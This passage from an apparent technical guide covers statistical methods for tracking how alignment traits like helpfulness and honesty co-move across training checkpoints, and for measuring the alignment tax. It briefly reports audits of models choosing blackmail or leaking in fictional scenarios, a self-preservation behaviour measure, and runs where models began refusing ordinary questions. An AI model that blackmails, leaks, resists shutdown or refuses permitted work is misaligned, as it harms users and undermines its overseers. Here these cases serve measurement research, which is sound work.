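Some score changes between checkpoints are real but short-lived. Each update pushes the model towards whatever its latest batch of data rewards, and the next batch may undo it. These changes are also noise for a developer who wants to know the trend, and testing with more questions or sampling more answers will not remove them.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this fluctuation in pretraining runs. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. They compared four measures of noise:

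- the spread between models that start from different random parameters
- the spread between models that see the training data in different orders
- the average movement between successive checkpoints over a whole run, after subtracting the overall improvement
- the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores, divided by their mean

Measuring the first two takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated training. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders, and scored about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints. Across benchmarks, the spread of the last checkpoints predicted the other three measures well. R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, was 0.82 for starting parameters, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for movement over the whole run. A developer can therefore use a single run to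 find out which metrics are noisy. The four amounts may still differ, and the benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics and code, not honesty or refusal.

They also tried three remedies, which they judged by how often two small models ranked in the same order as two large ones trained on the same data. Averaging each model's scores over its final checkpoints raised this rate from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised the rate by 2.6 points. The third remedy replaces right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio on MBPP, a coding test, from 2.0 to 41.8.

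Averaging is the easiest of these to apply to traits. Wang reanalysed two reinforcement-learning runs that began from the same checkpoint and were scored on 500 coding tasks. In a paired comparison, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5, making a doubtful difference clear. However, averaging across a break blurs it.

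The other remedies are riskier. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so the probability of one reference refusal may be a poor measure of whether it refuses. A test reduced to its least noisy parts may no longer cover the whole trait. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) followed checkpoints of one small Hindi model and dropped benchmarks that fluctuated a lot or did not rise steadily with training, including TruthfulQA, their only test of truthfulness. That was sensible for tracking general progress, but in a search for trade-offs the same rule would discard any metric whose trait was getting worse.

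*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating one fine-tuning recipe with new random seeds produced a spread between runs about twice the usual sampling error. A developer can ignore that spread when asking whether two traits separated in a particular run, but not when claiming that the recipe causes the separation.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Noise in the changes pulls their correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Its size depends on reliability, the share of the variance in the measured changes that comes from true changes:

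reliability = variance of true changes / (variance of true changes + variance of noise)

If the noise in the two metrics is independent, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose the true changes in each trait have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the paired example. Reliability is then 1/(1 + 1.4²), or about 0.34. A true correlation of 0.8 between helpfulness and honesty will appear as about 0.27, which a developer could easily mistake for decoupling.

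The effect can also change during a run. Early on, when the model is learning fast, the true changes might have a standard deviation of 4 points. Reliability is then 0.89 and the measured correlation is 0.71. If learning slows until the standard deviation is 1 point, the measured correlation falls to 0.27, although the true correlation is 0.8 throughout. A real break could produce a similar drop, so developers need to estimate reliability separately for the early and late parts of the run.

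One way to estimate the noise is to score the same checkpoints twice and correlate the two sets of changes between neighbouring checkpoints. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports a similar check on small game-playing agents, which are not language models. Across training runs, two evaluations of the same agents correlated at 0.81 for one design and 0.70 for another. Those correlations are between scores, and changes in score would probably be less reliable, because subtraction removes most of the real variation and keeps the errors of both scores.

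In principle, dividing the measured correlation by the reliability recovers the true correlation. Here that gives 0.27/0.34, or about 0.8. But if the developer had estimated the reliability at 0.25, the result would be about 1.1, which is impossible for a correlation. When reliability is this low, reducing the noise is better than correcting for it.

### Errors that scores share

Each checkpoint's error enters two successive changes with opposite signs. If a checkpoint scores 1 point too high by luck, the change leading up to it is 1 point too high and the next change is 1 point too low. Write T for the true score and e for the error. Then

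first change = T₂ − T₁ + e₂ − e₁

second change = T₃ − T₂ + e₃ − e₂

The covariance from e₂ is minus the variance of e₂, and the noise in each change has twice that variance, so the noise in successive changes has a correlation of −0.5. If the true changes are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1 point, successive measured changes in the example have a correlation of about −0.33. Noise alone therefore tends to produce a gain followed by a loss, and any test for a break has to allow for this.

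Scoring two traits on the same answers also makes their errors correlated. If those errors correlate at 0.5, unrelated traits in the example have a measured correlation of 0.33.

The errors in the two scores can also be negatively correlated. Suppose one batch of a checkpoint's answers happens to include more "I don't know" responses than usual. The honesty score rises because fewer answers are false, but the helpfulness score falls. If the errors correlate at −0.4, they almost cancel a true correlation of 0.8, leaving a measured correlation of about 0.01. Scoring the two traits on different questions removes the problem. If the traits must share questions, the developer can at least generate a separate batch of answers for each, although the errors from the questions will still be related.

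### Setting the schedule before the run

The developer first decides what size of change would matter, and then runs a small pilot on checkpoints from an earlier run. For example, eight answers to each of 200 questions are enough for rough estimates of ω², σ₁² and σ₂². To detect a change 80% of the time with a 5% rate of false alarms, the change must be 2.8 times its standard error. Rearranging Miller's formula gives

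n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/δ²

where δ is the smallest change that matters, as a fraction of the scale. Suppose ω², σ₁² and σ₂² are each 0.032, which gives the 1.4-point error of the example. Detecting a 3-point change then takes 838 questions with one answer each or 419 questions with four. The second design needs only half the questions but twice as many answers, so new questions are the better purchase when the developer can get them.

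Measuring co-movement is harder. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.8. It also assumes that true changes have a standard deviation of 1 point per interval and are independent from one interval to the next, so the total change over four intervals has a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Design for each metric | Noise in a change (points) | Reliability | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
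| 500 questions, 1 answer | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 500 questions, 4 answers | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 questions, 1 answer | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 500 questions, 1 answer, 4 times the spacing | 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Wider spacing improves reliability as much as four times the questions, and it takes less compute. But it leaves a quarter as many changes to correlate and can miss a short reversal. A reasonable compromise is to save checkpoints often and score them in groups of three, with longer gaps between groups. If short-lived fluctuation adds 1 point of noise to each checkpoint, averaging three checkpoints at each end of a change reduces the total noise in that change from 2.0 to 1.3 points. Separate groups should fall before and after any planned change of data or reward model, so that no average mixes the two. Heineman and colleagues found that five checkpoints gave a rough estimate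 of the fluctuation on almost every benchmark, but getting within 20% usually took about 20 checkpoints.

Extra judges are worth a modest part of the budget if absolute scores matter. In Messing's projections for the safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Spending 120 times the single-judge cost cut it by only another 5%.

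The pilot should include two models that the developer knows to differ, because a metric with little noise may also be insensitive. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers. The self-interest test could detect shifts as small as about 3 points when the copies reasoned before answering, and about 8 points when they did not. Yet the noisier setting, without reasoning, was much better at detecting a known difference. A copy trained on 75% harmful advice differed from one trained on good advice by 30 points without reasoning and by 1 point with it.

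Finally, the developer should score one checkpoint against itself, using two independent batches of its answers. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two scores excluded zero for two of them, the number expected by chance. If a developer's intervals exclude zero much more often than that, they are too narrow, and the cause is far easier to find before training starts.

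## Establishing how the traits moved together before

To show that two traits have stopped improving together, a developer first has to establish how they moved earlier in the run. Published correlations are a poor substitute because most are calculated across finished models, and such a correlation can have the opposite sign from the one within a single run.

### Models, checkpoints and prompts

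"Helpfulness and honesty improve together" can mean three things, none of which implies another: more helpful models tend to be more honest, honesty tends to rise between checkpoints of one run when helpfulness rises, or the prompts a model answers more helpfully are also the ones it answers more honestly.

Take three invented models with three late checkpoints each. Each cell gives helpfulness, then honesty:

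| Model | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40, 44 | 42, 43 | 44, 42 |
| Medium | 55, 59 | 57, 58 | 59, 57 |
| Large | 70, 74 | 72, 73 | 74, 72 |

In every run, honesty falls by one point for every two points that helpfulness rises, so the correlation within each run is −1. But larger models are better at both, so the correlation across the three final checkpoints is 1. Pooling all nine checkpoints gives a correlation of 0.98. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses a larger constructed example, in which students' hours of study correlate with their grades at 0.63 overall but at about −0.96 within each group of students.

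Averages over prompts can hide a trade-off too. Suppose that between two checkpoints, half the prompts gain 4 points of helpfulness and lose 1 of honesty, while the other half lose 1 point of helpfulness and gain 4 of honesty. Both averages rise by 1.5 points, although every prompt shows a trade-off. The two scores can also correlate across prompts at every checkpoint of a run whose averages are trading off, because easy questions tend to get answers that are both helpful and honest.

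Reversals also occur in real benchmark data. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared finished models' scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. The rank correlation was −0.635 in a curated group of 188 models, but about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes and suggest that selection or training style also matters. Size is not the whole explanation, because adjusting for it barely changed the correlation in the curated group, at −0.625, and left a correlation of +0.32 among the 3,502 leaderboard models with known sizes.

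### Levels and changes

A developer with a single run could correlate the two scores over its checkpoints. This will nearly always give a high number, because most scores rise during training. Suppose each trait gains 1 point per checkpoint over 20 checkpoints, with unrelated fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The steady rise contributes a variance of 33.25 to each series and the fluctuations contribute 4, so

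correlation of levels ≈ 33.25/(33.25 + 4) ≈ 0.89

The correlation between the changes is zero on average, because the fluctuations are unrelated.

Unrelated series can correlate strongly even without a steady trend. Udny Yule showed in 1926 that this often happens with random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and he called it "nonsense correlation". Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, cite a standard deviation of about 0.49 for the correlation between two long independent walks, and this spread doesn't shrink with more observations. They simulated pairs of walks with 5,000 steps and measured distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects curved relations. It averaged 0.50 for the walks and 0.025 for the steps that produced them.

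The usual permutation test shuffles one series in time and checks how often the shuffled data show an equally strong relation. It doesn't help with random walks. Zhu and Xie prove that the chance of the test wrongly declaring two independent random walks related approaches 1 as the walks get longer.

Changes are safer because they usually don't drift in this way. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) contrasts random walks with series that keep returning to a fixed average. When two series of the second type are independent, their correlation is approximately normal around zero in long samples, so we can use it to test whether two such series are related.

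Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, measured correlations between both the levels of two series and their changes in real training runs. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination. One series was the gap between training and validation accuracy, and the other was how differently individual examples pulled on the model's parameters; neither is an alignment trait. The average correlation within a run was 0.84 for levels and 0.59 for changes over one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Removing a straight-line trend from the levels lowered their correlation to 0.77, while removing a curved trend lowered it to 0.47 or 0.44, depending on the curve. This would be expected if both series flatten out late in training, because removing a straight line leaves that shared bend in place. Changes were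 still positively correlated in 85 of the 90 runs, but the levels had made the relation look considerably stronger.

Correlating the changes is not enough either. The toy model from the worked example gives these scores at seven checkpoints:

| t | Helpfulness | Honesty | Change in helpfulness | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −32.00 | −20.00 | | |
| 0.75 | −19.56 | −10.56 | +12.44 | +9.44 |
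| 0.5 | −10.25 | −4.25 | +9.31 | +6.31 |
| 0.25 | −4.06 | −1.06 | +6.19 | +3.19 |
| 0.12 | −2.08 | −0.64 | +1.98 | +0.42 |
| 0.06 | −1.45 | −0.73 | +0.63 | −0.09 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.45 | −0.27 |

The two traits' levels correlate at 0.99, even though honesty falls while helpfulness rises in the last two steps. Their changes also correlate at 0.99, even though honesty's eventually turn negative, because a correlation compares each change with that trait's average change, and both traits' gains shrink together. The minus signs in the last column do show the trade-off, as does the correlation between levels over the last three checkpoints alone, which is −0.93.

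A developer therefore needs the correlation of the changes, the average change in each trait, and the number of intervals in which both rose. Levels are still useful because noise affects them less. If a trait gains 0.3 points per checkpoint and the noise in each change is 1.4 points, single changes will look almost random, but the 6-point gain over 20 intervals will be obvious.

### Correlations between finished models

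Petrova and Burden provide the broadest evidence that alignment traits go together. They found a general factor across 24 models from nine developers. Over 904 scenarios, this factor accounted for 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the next factor, and 95.3% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive.

Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours that correlated negatively with the general factor. This correlation, called its loading, was only −0.113, so the factor accounts for about 1% of the variance in self-preservation. Its most negative correlation with another behaviour was −0.26, and with 24 models, a correlation smaller than about 0.4 in size could plausibly be due to chance. This looks more like no relation than a trade-off. The direction is also unclear. Petrova and Burden conclude that models with high general alignment show less self-preserving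 behaviour, but a 5 on their scale means exemplary conduct, so a negative loading would seem to mean that they show more.

They also suggest that training on one behaviour may improve others. That is possible, but they compared only finished models, which can't establish what happens during training. As in the invented example, two traits can be strongly positively related across models and still trade off in every run.

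Comparing only a few models can also make traits appear to trade off when they don't. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognised safe records in R-Judge with their safety scores on AgentHarm. The rank correlation was −0.64 among the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as chance would produce if the scores were unrelated. Even the estimate from 18 models varied from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

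The same audit tested whether more capable models were less likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. It measured capability with a combined score from two knowledge tests. A negative correlation means more capable models behaved worse.

| Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| 19 new ones | +0.07 | |
| All 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |

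Both intervals include zero, so the data don't establish that there was an earlier trade-off for newer models to escape. They don't establish a change either, because the estimated change between the original and the pooled group was +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The pooled group also includes the models that prompted the follow-up, so it isn't an independent check.

Within single developers, the correlations ranged from +0.71 for Anthropic's five models to −1.00 for Mistral's four. With only four models, a perfect ranking in either direction has a 1 in 12 chance of arising at random, so the individual figures mean little. The spread is still a reason for a developer to be reluctant to take its baseline from other companies' models.

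A correlation across models can have a narrow confidence interval and still depend on a single model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a correlation with a 95% interval from −0.76 to −0.36, yet leaving out one model could remove or even reverse it. The interval came from resampling each model's random seeds, so it didn't include the uncertainty from the choice of models.

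### Does the relation change with model size?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a bolder claim: reasoning and truthfulness compete in small models and improve together in large ones. The evidence comes from 63 base models, which have had pretraining but usually no post-training, in 16 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The measure of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family,

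coupling = change in TruthfulQA / change in HellaSwag

The critical size is where this ratio goes from negative to positive. In Pythia, a family of eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores correlate at −0.989. Amin puts Pythia's critical size at 3.5 billion parameters. Estimates for other families range from 0.12 billion for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Some families with carefully selected training data, such as Phi and Qwen3, show no competition at any size tested.

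The evidence for this is too thin to let a developer predict a trade-off from a model's size and training data, partly because each family has so few models. Only two Pythia models are larger than the supposed threshold of 3.5 billion parameters, so only one of the seven ratios lies wholly above it. The 95% interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and its upper end exceeds the size of the largest model in the family. The correlation of −0.989 across all eight models also makes a reversal among the largest unlikely.

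Falcon has three models and therefore two ratios. Amin considers three sizes enough, but if TruthfulQA scores didn't depend on size and varied only through noise, the middle-sized model would still score lowest a third of the time. If HellaSwag rose steadily with size, that dip would look like a move from competition to cooperation.

The ratios are also very noisy. A TruthfulQA score of about 31% on 817 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. If two models' results on individual questions correlate at 0.7, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Dividing by a HellaSwag gain of 4 points gives an error of about 0.3 in the ratio, and dividing by a gain of 1 point gives 1.3. Yet Amin classes a ratio below −0.1 as competition and one above +0.1 as cooperation. At a HellaSwag gain of 4 points, each cutoff corresponds to a change of about three correct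 answers on TruthfulQA.

One of the confirmations has a similar weakness. OLMo's HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points between its models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%. Amin treats the resulting ratio of zero as independent evidence of a transition. But the ratio would also be zero if TruthfulQA scores didn't depend on model size. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the formula for the boundary, so OLMo's position on that boundary doesn't test the formula.

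The choice of metric also affects how traits appear to move together. A base model imitates human writing, so a better one may repeat popular misconceptions more faithfully. Its TruthfulQA score can then fall even if its output matches its beliefs as often as before. Amin found that TruthfulQA was negatively related to tests of reasoning, common sense and knowledge, while pairs of tests without TruthfulQA were positively related at nearly every model size. Amin concludes that the competition is specific to truthfulness, but it could equally be specific to TruthfulQA. A second measure of truthfulness would be needed to distinguish the two.

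The evidence that the relation is still positive in today's largest models comes from neither test. Amin reports a correlation of +0.72 between a coding benchmark and a science benchmark across 34 recent models, which shows only that these two abilities tend to rise together. The correlation's size also depends on the sample. ZEHEN Labs' *The Hidden Alignment Transition in Language Model Scaling*, on Amin's own site, reports +0.85 for 20 models.

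More importantly for checkpoint monitoring, Amin compares models of different sizes, whereas a model's size stays fixed as it trains. *LLM360* (2023) scored 360 checkpoints from a single pretraining run of Amber, a model with seven billion parameters. Amber's HellaSwag score rose throughout while its TruthfulQA score appeared to fall, even though the model is at least as large as every critical size Amin lists. This doesn't refute Amin, since Amber belongs to none of the model families behind those estimates, but it does show that two scores can move apart during the training of a model that is large by Amin's standards.

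The relation during Amber's pretraining also did not carry over to post-training. AmberSafe, which the developers made from a late checkpoint with chat data and DPO, scored 55.4% on TruthfulQA, against 34.0% for the final base model. Both models scored 74.1% on HellaSwag. A baseline from pretraining would not have helped predict this difference.

Finally, Amin argues that the competition disappears after dividing each score by the model's width, the length of the vectors it uses internally. In Pythia, this changes the correlation from −0.989 to +0.963. But dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. For example, three invented models with widths of 1, 2 and 4 could have HellaSwag scores of 30, 45 and 60 and TruthfulQA scores of 25, 23 and 21, which correlate at −1. After division, the scores are 30, 22.5 and 15 for HellaSwag and 25, 11.5 and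 5.25 for TruthfulQA, which correlate at 0.98.

Amin acknowledges this problem and relies on a separate experiment, in which widening the output layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the similarity between its internal responses to reasoning and truthfulness prompts, from 0.64 to 0.81. This increase isn't a change in either test score, so it can't show that a wider model would answer more truthfully.

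Amin's broader suggestion, that model size and training data affect how traits relate, is still plausible. If it's true, a developer can't safely apply a small pilot model's baseline to a much larger run.

### What to keep in the baseline record

The baseline should cover a stretch of one training stage in which the data, rewards and weights stay the same. The developer should choose where it ends before looking at later scores. Otherwise the developer could easily end it just before the first bad checkpoint, which would make almost any run appear to contain a break.

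For each checkpoint, the record needs the training step, the scores with their standard errors, and a separate capability score. It also needs the versions of the prompts, the judge and the software. For each interval, it needs the change in every score, along with an estimate of how reliable those changes are. A summary might then read:

- Period: 12 intervals of 200 steps, with the same data and reward model
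- Average change per interval: helpfulness +0.9 points, honesty +0.4
- Both traits rose in 8 of the 12 intervals
- Correlation of changes: 0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.83

The last line uses the standard formula for independent observations, which is only approximate for successive changes, but 12 intervals are clearly too few to establish a moderately positive relation. With 30 intervals and the same correlation, the confidence interval would be 0.17 to 0.73. A developer with several similar runs can also calculate the correlation within each run and average the results, as Li, Fan and colleagues did. Pooling the checkpoints of all the runs would risk Simpson's paradox. Recalculating the correlation while leaving out one interval at a time shows whether it depends on a single unusual jump.

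The question-by-question results needed for paired comparisons also help establish the baseline. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems improved in separate post-training runs that started from the same base model. Between checkpoints from different families of runs, the gains on individual problems had a median correlation of 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. Past runs can therefore help a developer predict which prompts a new run will improve and notice when it improves different ones.

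Part of that agreement came from measuring gains against the same base scores. If a base model gets a problem wrong by bad luck, every later checkpoint appears to have improved on it. When each side of the comparison used a separate sample of the base model's answers, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.37 for one base model and from 0.34 to 0.28 for the other. A developer who compares gains across runs should sample new answers from the starting checkpoint for each run.

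Finally, the baseline should use different prompts from the ones the developer uses to pick the best checkpoint. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of safety training for agents that act in simulated environments, used the same 32 tasks to choose checkpoints and to report their results, so success or failure on one task changed the score by about 3 points. A checkpoint chosen for its high score on so few tasks has probably been lucky, and the next one is likely to score lower even if the model hasn't got worse. If the baseline starts or ends at the chosen checkpoint, that drop could be mistaken for the start of a trade-off.

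If the interval for the baseline correlation includes zero, the developer can say that both traits improved, but not that they moved together. A correlation near zero later in the run would then not be evidence that the traits had decoupled.

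## Measuring what alignment training gains and costs

Once a developer knows how two traits used to move together, the next step is to measure what gets worse when one of them improves. An alignment tax is the loss in other abilities or traits that comes with alignment training. This tax can shrink, disappear or become a gain when the comparison changes, so the developer should choose the comparison before seeing the result.

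### Choosing the comparison

The obvious baseline is the model before alignment training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, defines the tax as any drop in the reasoning score from before that training to after it. This comparison shows whether the model has lost an ability, but not whether the alignment data caused the loss, because almost any further training changes a model's scores.

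To find the cause, the developer needs a control run, which starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same amount of compute but leaves out the alignment data. If A is an ability score and T is the score for the trait that the alignment data targets, then

tax = A(control) − A(aligned)

gain = T(aligned) − T(control)

exchange rate = tax / gain

The exchange rate is the number of points lost on one metric for each point gained on the other. Here is an invented example:

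| Model | Coding | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 50 |
| Control | 76 | 52 |
| Aligned model | 74 | 62 |

The aligned model scores 4 points higher on coding than the starting model, so by this measure there is no alignment tax. It scores 2 points lower on coding than the control and 10 points higher on honesty, an exchange rate of 0.2 coding points lost per honesty point gained. Both results are correct because training improved the model's coding, but by 2 points less than the same compute would have without the alignment data.

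A control can also make a tax look smaller. If the control's coding score had fallen to 66 and the aligned model's to 64, then 4 of the 6 lost points would have come from further training in general.

Exchange rates are noisy. With a standard error of 1.4 points, as in the earlier paired example, the 95% interval for the 2-point tax runs from −0.7 to 4.7. Even if the 10-point gain were exact, the exchange rate could be between −0.07 and 0.47. A smaller gain makes the rate noisier because the gain is the denominator, as with Amin's ratios, so the developer should always report the tax and the gain next to the rate.

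The evaluation should test abilities that the alignment data doesn't cover, since nothing in that data helps preserve them. A reasonable set would include reading, mathematics, code, translation, instruction following, refusals of harmless requests, and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

The scoring rule can also affect the measured loss. Several studies of the alignment tax use SQuAD, a reading test whose F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "1867" and the model answers "It was signed in 1867", only one of its five words matches, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. A model that writes only "1867" scores 1. If alignment training makes answers longer, part of a measured loss in reading could be a change of style. Marking the same answers as right or wrong would reveal this.

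### The first measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the worry that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones, which they called a tax. They tested for it by prompting models rather than training them, using 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

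On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. But changing the format of the questions affected scores far more than the prompt did. A developer who formats the questions differently for the aligned model and the control could therefore easily mistake an effect of formatting for a loss caused by alignment.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that alignment training itself lowered performance on some tasks, a loss they called an "alignment tax". After they used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, scores fell on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. They worried that developers would avoid an alignment method with a high tax and keep using unaligned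 models.

Mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced all of these losses without making people like the answers less. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation stayed below. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and neither DROP nor SQuAD fully recovered. The comparison with GPT-3 also includes the effects of the supervised fine-tuning that came before RLHF, so it doesn't isolate how much of the loss came from reinforcement learning.

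Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the alignment tax from RLHF depended on model size. After RLHF, their small models did worse on many tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. This suggests that a small pilot run could overstate the tax for a large model.

### Reward and ability during one run

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the tax at several checkpoints of one run. Its baseline was OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, already fine-tuned on conversations, so the tax it measured comes from RLHF alone.

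The main experiments used rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Common-sense question answering rose at first and then fell, so its trade-off with the reward began only partway through training.

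The gain here is the reward that training directly raised, which may overstate the improvement in the answers. The result also comes from one small model. Still, a reversal like this would distort an exchange rate calculated from the endpoints. Take an invented run with a similar shape:

| Checkpoint | Honesty | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 56 | 64 |
| 2 | 60 | 66 |
| 3 | 62 | 64 |
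| 4 | 63 | 61 |

After checkpoint 2, the model loses 5 points of common sense while gaining 3 of honesty, or about 1.7 points lost per point gained. In the last interval, it loses 3 points per point gained. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints hides this alignment tax, because over the whole run honesty gains 13 points and common sense gains 1. A developer deciding whether to continue training needs the recent rate, because stopping at checkpoint 2 would keep most of the honesty gain and all of the common sense gain. The control needs scores at the same checkpoints, in case it also peaks and declines.

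Ouyang and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000. The model scored above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuAD at the start of training and slightly below it at the end.

Researchers who measure only the end of training can also mistake a failed run for an alignment tax. When Lin and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, some models suddenly began refusing questions or writing incomplete sentences. Answers got shorter and the reward dropped sharply. The final checkpoint of such a run would show a huge loss of ability with no gain in exchange.

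Lin and colleagues also tested whether the tax was avoidable. Their best simple remedy was to average the model's parameters before and after RLHF:

averaged parameters = (1 − α) × before + α × after

Changing α from 0 to 1 produces a range of models between the two. At a given reward, these models kept more ability than those produced by nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. Replaying pretraining data did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data.

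Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, that old and new tasks both use. In their simplified theory, each model relies on n features, m of which are shared. When the tasks are similar, averaging strengthens the signal behind the averaged model's accuracy by a factor of √(2n/(n + m)). This factor is about 1.4 if the models share no features and 1 if they share them all, so averaging helps most when the models have learned different features that are useful for the same task.

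They then chose separate values of α for different groups of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a finished model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The common sense score barely changed. On a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose by only 0.2 points, which could easily be noise, but the reading score rose by 1.3. The alignment gain therefore didn't require all of the loss in ability.

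### Reasoning models that lose accuracy

The clearest recent evidence of a large alignment tax comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three of these models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes through the data. One of the two datasets, DirectRefusal, paired every harmful question with a refusal and the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning that varied with the question.

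They measured safety as the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. The table uses their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Safety data | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Loss on GPQA (points) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 59.6 | 23.2 | 0.39 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 29.6 | 7.1 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 44.4 | 15.2 | 0.34 |
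| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 8.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 28.3 | 14.6 | 0.52 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | −1.0 | 8.1 | none |

DirectRefusal made the models much safer, but they lost more accuracy for each point of safety gained. The loss also depended on the test. On the mathematics test MATH500, s1.1-32B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, a loss of 0.72 points for each point of safety gained.

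Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning seem to trade off unavoidably in this kind of training, but in the last row, SafeChain made LIMO32B both worse at science and slightly more likely to give harmful answers. Both traits declined, so there is no exchange rate to calculate. DeepSeek32B's 1-point loss with SafeChain amounts to two questions on a 198-question test, far too few to establish that safety training reduced its reasoning ability.

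Here too, the choice of baseline affects whether training appears to have reduced reasoning ability or safety. All three reasoning models came from the same ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct. Compared with s1.1-32B, the SafeChain version was safer, but its average accuracy over three tests was 7.1 points lower. Compared with Qwen, its accuracy was 15.6 points higher, but it gave harmful answers 14.1 points more often.

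The study also lacked a control fine-tuned on the same amount of neutral data, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the safety content. Training on a thousand examples with a one-line thought may have taught the models to reason less. The safety metric covers only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the models also began refusing ordinary questions. Huang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

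Later work has examined what makes the tax large. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result that safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance. This seems to conflict with the large tax from DirectRefusal, but shortened reasoning may still teach a model to consider the question, which one fixed sentence does not do.

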